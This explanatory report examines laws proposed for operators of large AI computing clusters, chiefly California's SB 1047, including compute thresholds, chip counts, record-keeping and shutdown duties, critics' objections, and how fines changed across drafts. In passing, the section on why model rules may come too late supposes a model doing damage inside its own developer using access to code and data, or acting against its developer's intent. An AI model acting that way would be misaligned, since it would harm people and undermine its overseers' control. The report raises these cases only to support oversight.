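# Regulating the operators of AI computing clusters: the reasons for it and its limits

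## What is a computing cluster, and how do laws measure one?

A computing cluster is a group of computers, connected by fast links, that work together on one job. Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms run clusters that large. Since 2023, some American lawmakers and officials have proposed legal duties for those firms, in addition to duties for the companies that train the models. The best-known proposal is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047. Among other things, it would have required the operator of a large cluster to assess whether a customer meant to train a very large model on it. The bill passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

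A rule for large clusters needs to define "large." SB 1047 and the federal proposals of the same period set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second (a 1 followed by 20 zeros). Which clusters meet that threshold depends on how one counts operations and on the year.

### Chips, training and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, with a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, defines an operation as one such calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of these operations in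 parallel. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a chip announced by the American company NVIDIA in 2022 that can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. People in the field call computing power "compute", whether they mean operations per second or the total number of operations.

Training sets a model's weights. The computers run examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this a great many times. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips compute an output for each new input.

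A large training run splits one job across many chips. Each chip handles a share of the examples or of the model, and the chips must repeatedly exchange results before they can continue, so slow links leave expensive hardware idle. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in the same place, though distributed training across several sites joined by slower links loosens that requirement. Inference is easier to divide because a company can run many copies of a model side by side, and the copies exchange little data. The same chips can usually do both training and inference.

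According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of more than 500 machines, the compute that went into the most notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 each year from 2010. Most of that growth came from larger clusters. By 2025, the leading clusters had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware, and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

### Developers, operators and providers

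The developer is the company or body that trains a model. The cluster operator runs the machines. A compute provider is a cluster operator that lets other people use its machines, usually for rent. (Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" more broadly, so that it takes in companies that run clusters only for themselves. They did not want a technology company to escape the rules by calling its own use internal.)

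AI developers and the operators of the clusters they use are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading developers, but *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that their cloud partners own virtually all of the compute they use. Elsewhere, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a data center that held the size record in late 2024, and Anthropic as its user. SpaceXAI also trains its own Grok models, so it is a developer, a cluster operator and a compute provider. Google is all three as well. Meta is a developer and an operator but hardly a provider, because it runs its clusters mainly for itself.

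SB 1047 defined developers and operators separately. A developer was a person who "performs the initial training" of a large enough model, and an operator was a person who "operates a computing cluster". A company that did both would have had both sets of duties.

### A total for the model, a speed for the cluster

Laws of this type use two quantities that are easy to confuse, because both are based on counts of operations and expressed as large powers of ten. A training threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, however long the training took. A cluster threshold applies to the number of operations the machines could perform each second if every chip ran at full capacity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two differ in the same way as the distance a car has covered and its top speed.

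SB 1047 defined a computing cluster by its speed, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. It used the total number of operations in training to define a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if the further training took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

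Converting one quantity to the other requires the time and the utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve. This share is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in one calculation, and 40% is a convenient round figure.

Total operations = top speed x utilisation x time

A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, does 10^20 x 0.4 = 4 x 10^19 operations a second. It needs 10^26 / (4 x 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to do 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth of the size needs about 290 days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, the largest it knows of, took about 5 x 10^26 operations, which the threshold cluster would need about 145 days to do.

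So the two thresholds fit together only if a training run is assumed to last about a month. The cluster threshold covers machines that could produce a covered model in that time and leaves out slower ones. A cluster with a third of the threshold speed would take 87 days, which is a plausible length for a training run. Heim and colleagues assumed 90 days when they estimated that 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s. Their figure looks high, since about 38,000 would be enough at the chip's 16-bit speed (explained below). But even 60,000 H100s perform only 6 x 10^19 operations per second by that measure. A cluster that could comfortably train a covered model in three months might therefore have fallen outside the definition of a computing cluster.

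### The definition taken apart

The California Legislature defined a computing cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected" by data center links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The set also had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second and be usable for training AI.

"Transitively" means that the links can run through other machines. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even with no cable directly between them. Where a cluster ends therefore depends on the speed of the links. Two halls of chips joined only by an 80-gigabit line would be two clusters, and each would have to reach 10^20 by itself.

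A threshold of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 gigabytes per second) is low for identifying machines built for AI. When NVIDIA (2022) launched the H100, it said the direct connections between neighbouring chips carry 900 gigabytes per second. For its newest chip, Rubin, it lists 450 gigabytes per second of ordinary network capacity per chip, counting both directions. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, also used 100 gigabits. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed reporting rules under that order that raised the figure to 300 (Mayer Brown, 2024), which modern AI clusters also exceed easily.

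"Theoretical maximum" means the speed on the specification sheet. This measure is practical because an operator can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, without knowing anything about a customer's work. Because it uses rated speed, an idle cluster counts the same as a busy one. A cluster used only for inference also counts, since the machines need only be capable of training.

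Measuring a cluster is difficult because a chip has several rated speeds. The speed depends partly on number format. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed. The rated speed doubles again with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when some of the weights are zero in a set pattern. NVIDIA's current specification for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit, both with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figures are half that.

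SB 1047 did not specify a number format or whether to count sparsity. On the most cautious reading, 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic it is about 50,500, and using the highest figure on the chip's data sheet it is about 25,000. The Commerce Department's draft in the Federal Register (2024) was more specific. It measured performance "for AI training, without sparsity", and under an accompanying note companies were to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as is customary in the industry. But it did not fix the number of bits either, so the count could still vary by a factor of two for the H100 and by more for later chips.

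### How many chips is that in 2026?

When lawmakers chose the threshold, it was about the capacity of the largest machines in existence. SB 1047 passed its final vote on 29 August 2024. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on 2 September, which made it the biggest AI data center in the world. Its capacity was just below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and twice the threshold in 8-bit. That month, the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the department's own thresholds for models and clusters.

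NVIDIA's Rubin chip was in full production by late 2026. The table compares it with the H100, leaving sparsity out throughout.

| Chip | Number format | Operations per second, one chip | Chips needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 x 10^15 | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 x 10^15 | 50,500 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 x 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 x 10^15 | 5,700 |
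| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 x 10^15 | 2,900 |

NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so forty racks pass the threshold if their performance is measured in 4-bit arithmetic. The company's reference design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 chips. By that ratio, forty racks need around 7 megawatts. For comparison, 101,000 H100s can draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Google builds its chips into units called pods. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced a pod of 9,600 chips with a speed of 1.21 x 10^20 operations per second, enough for a single pod to cross the line. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* specifies that this is a 4-bit figure. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed that pod as "coming soon". Customers could already rent the previous generation, but it takes three of those pods to cross the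 line.

Some of this shrinkage comes from counting operations in different formats as equal. A 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and a developer who trains in 16-bit gains nothing from the bottom row of the table. Within one format, the number of chips still falls by a factor of four in 16-bit and nearly nine in 8-bit. That is a large change for one threshold to cover, and the loose wording makes it larger. The highest and lowest readings of SB 1047's definition differ by a factor of four for the H100 and more than twelve for Rubin, because NVIDIA also advertises a 4-bit inference speed for Rubin of 50 x 10^15 operations per second with sparsity. At that speed, 2,000 chips would reach the threshold.

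The largest sites are now far above the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents by 2026, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's next site, would reach 1.4 million that year, or 28 times the threshold. (An H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100 chip, which Epoch AI compares in 8-bit arithmetic.) Much smaller clusters can also exceed the threshold. NVIDIA is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a national AI cluster of 27,500 Rubin chips, which would pass 10^20 even in 16-bit arithmetic.

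As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers smaller installations and more operators. A lawmaker who wants to reach only the few largest operators therefore has to keep raising it. But a lawmaker concerned with what a cluster can produce has a reason to leave it alone, because 25,000 new chips can train the same model in a month as 101,000 old ones using the same number format. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the training threshold by regulation from 2027, but it included no such provision for the 10^20 threshold in its definition of a computing cluster. The Commerce Department expected to update both of its thresholds as the technology changed.

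## Why regulate the cluster operator as well as the model developer?

Supporters of duties for cluster operators argue that governments can find, count and cut off compute more easily than anything else that goes into an AI model, and that the company running the machines can check what the developer reports. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made a detailed case for the first claim in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the group did not agree on which of its policy ideas would be desirable.

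Developing a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are information. Once someone posts them online, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, and no government can take the copies back. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that sit in a building, draw power and have a limited capacity, so work for one customer leaves less for the others. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is highly concentrated.

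### The four properties in 2026

AI computing clusters are detectable because they are so large. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 could draw about 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. By September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, it had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

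That is a good result for a research group with no legal powers, but it leaves out more than half of the total. In the United States, Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, but a cluster of Rubin chips can pass SB 1047's cluster threshold on roughly 7 to 63 megawatts, depending on the number format. So a government that wanted a list of all such clusters would probably need the operators to declare them. Someone inside a data center also has to report which models are on it, because, as Sastry and colleagues note, finding the data center does not reveal this.

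Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with RSA, an encryption algorithm that the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Of the four properties, excludability bears most directly on operators, because they control access to the machines. There are also few operators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Rules that bound those five American companies would cover most of it. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it tracks who owns the hardware, not which country it is in.

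Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their rated speed. Sastry and colleagues call compute easy to measure, unlike talent, which nobody can measure well. That is a little optimistic, given how many ways SB 1047's definition of a cluster can be read, but a law could avoid this problem by specifying a number format and excluding sparsity.

TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts NVIDIA's share of the market for AI graphics processors at 88%. It also reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The 88% figure overstates NVIDIA's share of all AI chips because it counts only graphics processors. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed itself.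 There are Chinese alternatives, but Epoch AI estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia built with Huawei's chips has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

This concentration supports controls on chips more directly than it supports duties for operators. It matters for operators because a company can hardly assemble a very large cluster without buying from suppliers that governments already know. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's top four or five customers have brought in about half of its data center revenue. But Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is already narrowing.

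### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who can build the most capable models and who is doing so. Allocation means steering compute towards work a government favours, for example by giving researchers time on a publicly funded machine. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks the rules, for example by withholding compute. Operators matter mainly for visibility and enforcement, since a government can allocate compute by spending its own money.

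Most product regulation applies when a company sells a product or someone uses it, and governments could regulate AI models the same way. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but consider them insufficient for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes relatively little compute, so nobody can reliably find every copy. Thieves can steal the weights and run the model. A model can also do damage inside the company that made it, before any release, especially if it has access to the company's code and data. Training happens before all of this and is much harder to hide. This argument depends on dangerous models taking a lot of compute to train, and Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised ones may not.

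### A second set of records

The argument so far supports regulating compute, which a government could do by asking developers how much they use. Governments have largely done this. Ansari examined the European Union's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing arrangements, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

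Heim and colleagues warn that self-reports may become less reliable as developers gain more from obscuring their results. A developer just above a threshold can avoid costs and delays by reporting a figure just below it, or by not reporting at all. Failure to report is harder for a regulator to deal with, because there is no document to check.

A compute provider has records of its own, because it needs to know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, in order to send a bill. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and uses them at 40% of their 16-bit speed:

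40,000 x 0.99 x 10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 million = 1.2 x 10^26 operations

If that was a single training run, it exceeded SB 1047's training threshold of 10^26 operations. If the developer hasn't reported such a run, the regulator has a reason to ask about it. There may be an innocent explanation, since the customer could have run hundreds of small experiments or used the chips to serve a finished model to the public. The regulator can't tell which from the customer's bill, and how much more an operator can find out is a harder technical question.

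The same arithmetic can clear a customer. Over 90 days, 5,000 H100s cannot reach 10^26 operations even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a provider can rule out a covered model without knowing anything about the work. (This holds only if the customer is not also renting elsewhere.)

If the developer and the cluster operator both keep records, hiding a training run requires them to collude or one to deceive the other. Heim and colleagues present regulating operators as an addition to developers' duties, and they also give practical reasons for it. One operator typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator can deal with fewer firms. Operators can also identify the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter and leave the rest alone. Heim and colleagues consider this approach more precise than restricting chip exports, because an operator can limit or end a service at any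 time, whereas an exported chip is hard to get back.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues divide an operator's work into four roles. As a securer, it protects its buildings, machines and networks against threats such as the theft of a model's weights. The United States already requires security measures of data centers that handle health records. As a record keeper, the operator records who its customers are and how much compute they use. If an AI system later malfunctions and injures someone, investigators could use these records to trace who developed it and who was running it.

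As a verifier, the operator compares a customer's account of its work with what the machines did. If a developer said it used its compute to train several small models, each below the threshold, the operator would check whether the pattern of use fits that description. As an enforcer, the operator limits or refuses service. It could withhold the compute for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

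These roles place very different demands on a company. Record keeping mostly means retaining data that providers already collect, and Heim and colleagues rate it as highly feasible. Verification requires the operator to investigate its customer and make a judgement. Mistakes in enforcement are more serious, because they could halt a project that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues therefore keep verification and enforcement separate. The government might order a cutoff based on its own intelligence, and an operator that finds a violation might only have to report it. They also suggest an appeals process.

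Heim and colleagues propose that, in many cases, operators keep their records and hand them over only when a law or warrant requires it. Operators would report automatically only in cases such as very large training runs. This limits how much a regulator can learn about ordinary customers and how much spies can learn from the regulator. Sastry and colleagues take the risk of spying seriously, because a government file on who is training what would be valuable to rival companies and states.

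### How good is the comparison with banks and airlines?

Governments often require private companies to help enforce rules on their customers. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines must verify passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks must verify their customers, keep records and help stop illicit payments under international standards against money laundering. Cloud companies already have to report child sexual abuse material. There are far fewer operators of very large clusters than banks, so the operators should be easier to supervise.

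The comparison with banks and airlines is weaker because a cluster operator normally sees less of what its customers are doing. A bank moves the money itself, so it knows the amount, the sender and the recipient. An airline can scan a bag. A cluster operator knows how many chips a customer is using, but normally does not look at the customer's code or data. Banks also look for signs of crimes, whereas training a large model is legal. An operator would usually be looking for a missing notification or safety measure, which it could not recognise without information from the developer or the government.

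A large bank has millions of customers and can easily afford to lose one, but some AI clusters have only one customer. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of New Carlisle and OpenAI as the only user of Abilene. An operator that refused to serve its only customer could be left with billions of dollars' worth of idle hardware, so it would be unwise to count on it to refuse unless the law clearly required it. A know-your-customer duty (a duty to establish who a customer is and what the service is for) would also add little at these sites, since Amazon, which operates New Carlisle, already knows who Anthropic is. The duty would do more where customers are unfamiliar, such as a shell company renting chips on behalf of someone else. For the largest developers, then, the useful part of the bank model is the record keeping.

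### Is this just regulating computers?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the premise that AI compute can be regulated separately from other computing. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Mueller argues that what people call AI grew out of ordinary computing and depends on devices, networks, data and software that serve countless other purposes, so there is no clear line between governing AI and governing everything digital. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller examined five proposals for governing AI and concluded that controlling AI capabilities would require control over all four of those components, or "total control of distributed computing". In Mueller's view, this would reduce freedom of expression, weaken competition and dangerously centralise power. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead.

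Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, returned to the theme in June 2026, after Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes an earlier article by the group, which warned that an effective pause "would involve systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide". It also cites the American government's long campaign to keep strong encryption from civilians. Sastry and colleagues draw a different lesson from this history. They argue that the failure to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm shows that algorithms are hard to control, which is a reason to focus on hardware.

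Supporters of regulation usually reply to Mueller that the rules can be narrow. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute, and Heim and colleagues want to cover only the few companies that can develop or deploy the most advanced models. The definition in SB 1047 was also narrow, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, far beyond the capacity of a laptop, an office network or an ordinary web server. The phrase "total control of distributed computing" exaggerates a duty that applies to a few dozen very large clusters.

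Mueller's claim about what those clusters do is better supported. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. A threshold based on capacity will therefore cover many machines that never train an advanced model. This matters little if the operator only has to act when a customer wants an exceptionally large amount of compute, but it matters more if the operator has to monitor and report on all of its customers.

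The objection also gets stronger as the rules expand. If developers can avoid a rule by using smaller clusters, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold or register every chip. If they can go abroad, the remedy is to bring in other governments and give them some way to check on each other. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, and even physical limits on how chips connect to one another, though they do not endorse every idea they list. Each of these steps puts more ordinary computing under supervision, as Mueller predicts.

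Whether regulating applications would be enough depends on when a model becomes dangerous. If harm arises only when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, rules for those uses are cheaper and less intrusive than supervising clusters. If a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it or it could act in ways its developer did not intend, rules for applications come too late. Sastry and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. The Internet Governance Project is much more sceptical, at least of the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Anyone who shares that scepticism has little reason to accept the burdens of supervising clusters.

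### When the operator is the developer, or its investor

The argument for a second set of records assumes that the operator and the developer are independent, but often they are not. The table shows how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and lists their main suppliers.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Main suppliers |
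|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Itself |

The figures are uncertain (the range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million), but OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the total. For most of the rest, the operator and the developer belong to the same corporate group. Even where they are separate, the operator may have a stake in the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Reporting a violation could reduce the value of that stake.

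Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both companies benefit from rapid progress. Their broad definition of a compute provider already covers companies that run clusters only for themselves. They also call for more outside scrutiny of these companies and suggest a scheme for whistleblowers. In the longer term, they propose rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, which governments could enforce through operating licences or by controlling access to advanced chips. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several of these partnerships in January 2024.

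These measures would help, but most of them replace the intermediary with something else. If Google trains a model on its own cluster, both reports come from Google, so the regulator has to rely on inspectors, auditors or employees who are willing to speak up. An operator duty still has some value here because it makes the company keep records that an inspector can compare with the chips in the building and the electricity they use. A company hiding a training run would also have to falsify two reports, possibly with the help of staff in different departments. But the government has to do much of the checking that an independent provider would otherwise have done.

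Some newer arrangements have the opposite problem. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own Grok models. A competitor has less reason to cover up a customer's violation, although it still wants the rent. But it has more reason to want to know how the customer trains its models, and a duty to verify the customer's work would give it a legal excuse to look. A law would therefore need to restrict what such an operator may examine and which of its employees may see the results.

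Developers and cluster operators may also become less likely to be separate companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. If Anthropic runs those chips itself, it would operate some of its own clusters.

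## What have lawmakers asked of cluster operators?

California's SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to identify their largest customers, keep records about them and be able to shut down their work. These duties, in section 22604, take up about a page of a bill of more than 20 pages. Operators would not have had to report anything unless the state's Attorney General asked. The federal government was planning reporting rules for clusters at about the same time, but President Trump revoked the executive order they were based on in January 2025. The main laws and bills that have followed concentrate on developers.

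### Which customers counted?

Under California's SB 1047, the cluster threshold determined which operators had duties, and a separate test determined which customers those duties concerned. The duties covered any customer using compute "sufficient to train a covered model", whatever the purpose. A company that rented 40,000 H100s to run a finished chatbot for the public could have met this test as easily as a company training a new model.

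The drafters may have intended this, since one of the duties refers to resources used "to train or operate" models. There is also a practical reason for it, because an operator can't exclude inference customers until it has asked them what they are doing. But operators would have kept files on some companies that never trained a covered model and never meant to.

The test has no time limit, and almost any number of chips can train a covered model eventually. Even 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed would do 10^26 operations in eight years. An operator writing its policy would therefore have had to choose a time limit. With a limit of one year, the duties would have applied to any customer with about 8,000 H100s or more, provided the work also met the cost threshold.

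The bill's $100 million cost test would also have excluded some customers. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost more than $100 million only if the market price is above $1.43 an hour. On Rubin chips the same work takes about 17 million chip-hours, so the price would have to be above $5.76. Faster chips would have brought more clusters above the operators' threshold of 10^20 operations per second, while cheaper computing would have made it harder for a customer's work to reach $100 million. Some smaller operators might have had to write policies that applied to none of their customers.

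The trigger may have been even lower, because SB 1047 set lower thresholds for further training of an existing covered model, and resources sufficient for that training are arguably "sufficient to train a covered model". An operator would not normally know whether a customer already had a covered model, so a cautious operator would have applied the lower thresholds to every customer.

The word "customer" excludes a company's use of its own machines. If Meta had trained a covered model on its own cluster, it would have had all the duties of a developer, but section 22604 would have added little because there was no customer to identify. Heim and colleagues tried to close this gap by defining compute providers broadly. The bill also defined a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so it did not apply to clusters run by government bodies.

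### What the operator had to do

Section 22604 required operators to have written policies and procedures for six tasks. The first was to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose, the email address and telephone details used to verify that identity, and the means and source of payment. The payment details could include a bank, a credit card number or a cryptocurrency wallet.

Asking for a credit card number suits small customers better than one spending $100 million. The wording closely follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to help investigators trace foreign hackers who rent American servers. Those hackers are often anonymous and spend little, unlike the well-known companies that rent most of the capacity of very large AI clusters.

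The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Only this one of the six tasks required a judgement about the customer's work. The bill did not specify what evidence the operator should look at or how sure it should be. It only required operators to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. An operator that asked the customer, received a plausible answer and filed it could probably have argued that it had complied.

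If a customer repeatedly used enough compute, the operator had to validate the original information and repeat the assessment "prior to each utilization". That is clear enough for a customer who rents a cluster for three months, leaves, and comes back, but less clear for one that uses a site continuously, as OpenAI does at Abilene and Anthropic does at New Carlisle. If the whole tenancy counts as a single utilisation, the operator might never have to repeat these checks, even if the customer starts several new training runs. An annual check would have been simpler, and stricter for these customers.

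The fourth task was to keep the IP addresses the customer used to access or administer the cluster, with the date and time of each access. Investigators could use these records to find out who controlled a shell company's account, although a careful customer can hide its location by connecting through another machine.

The operator then had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. It is unclear whether these include the customer records. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned plain-language guide, the Attorney General would receive records of the operator's compliance but not the customer records. The bill's text does not make that distinction. Collecting a customer's identity is an action taken under the section, so a record of that action could well include the identity.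 This matters for enforcement because the information customers gave is much more useful to an investigator than proof that the operator asked for it.

Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control. This applied to all of the customer's models, including ones far too small to be covered models. The bill required only the capability, and did not say when the operator should use it or who could order it to. A developer, by contrast, had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown, and to take account of the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill gave operators no equivalent instruction, although shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could do serious damage whoever does it.

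The California Legislature also added a privacy provision after the July draft. Operators could set reasonable requirements for customers to avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold, for example by asking a company for corporate contact details instead of an employee's.

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for operators. SB 1047 would have made operators record keepers, given them a small part of the verifier's role, and equipped them to act as enforcers. It would have assigned the specific duty to protect customers' models from theft to developers, not operators. An operator that learned a customer was about to train a covered model would not have had to tell the state, check that the customer had a safety protocol, or refuse service.

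The records' usefulness would therefore have depended on whether the Attorney General asked for them. Developers had to file a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using a covered model for anything beyond training and testing. Operators' records could have confirmed a statement once it was filed, but if a developer never filed one, nothing would have prompted the Attorney General to ask the operator. The simplest remedy would have been to ask every large operator for its records once a year, which the bill appears to have allowed.

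### Why were the fines so different?

An operator that violated section 22604 faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for the first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations.

A developer's maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a $100 million training run, the smallest that could bring a new model under the rules, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The $10 million penalty is 200 times an operator's fine for a first violation, and the gap would have been wider for larger runs.

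But the state could collect the larger penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, while it could fine an operator for a missing record that harmed no one. This makes sense if the operator's duties are mainly clerical. Failing to record a customer's identity doesn't hurt anyone, so a penalty that depended on harm would almost never apply.

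A $50,000 fine is 0.05% of what a customer would pay for $100 million of compute, so an operator that cared only about money might have accepted the fine to keep the customer. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages, legal fees and a court order requiring compliance. The bill didn't explicitly limit the larger, harm-based penalty to developers either, so a lawyer might have tried to apply it to an operator whose violation led to a disaster. The separate clause for operators suggests that legislators didn't intend this.

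### How the operator duties changed during 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators rewrote the operator duties several times before the final vote. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of 20 March. The 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) has most of the final wording but a very different penalty.

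| Provision | 20 March draft | 3 July draft | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator assesses | Whether the customer intends to deploy a covered model | Whether the customer intends to train one | Whether the customer intends to train one |
| When it repeats the checks | Every year | Before each use | Before each use |
| Shutdown capability | For emergencies | For resources used to train or operate the customer's models | For resources used to train or operate the customer's models |
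| Public price list | Required | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine for an operator's first violation | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of the training compute | $50,000 |

The wording changed from "deploy" to "train" in June, which made the operator's question fit the rest of the bill, where a developer's duties begin before training. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still uses "deploy", although it otherwise describes a late version of the bill.

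The June amendments also dealt with open-source developers' fear that SB 1047 would make them build a shutdown switch into every copy of their models, which anyone can download. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the committee redefined a full shutdown so that the capability could be in the hardware used to train or run a model, instead of the model itself, and excluded copies outside the developer's control. The hardware option is a good argument for involving operators, because a company that controls the power supply to the chips can stop a model without having altered it beforehand, though it cannot stop a copy running on someone else's chips.

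The March and July drafts would also have regulated prices. An operator would have had to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" for access to its cluster and avoid unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive behaviour in deciding who got access and at what price. The drafts allowed discounts for public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. Developers that sold access to covered models would have had a matching duty.

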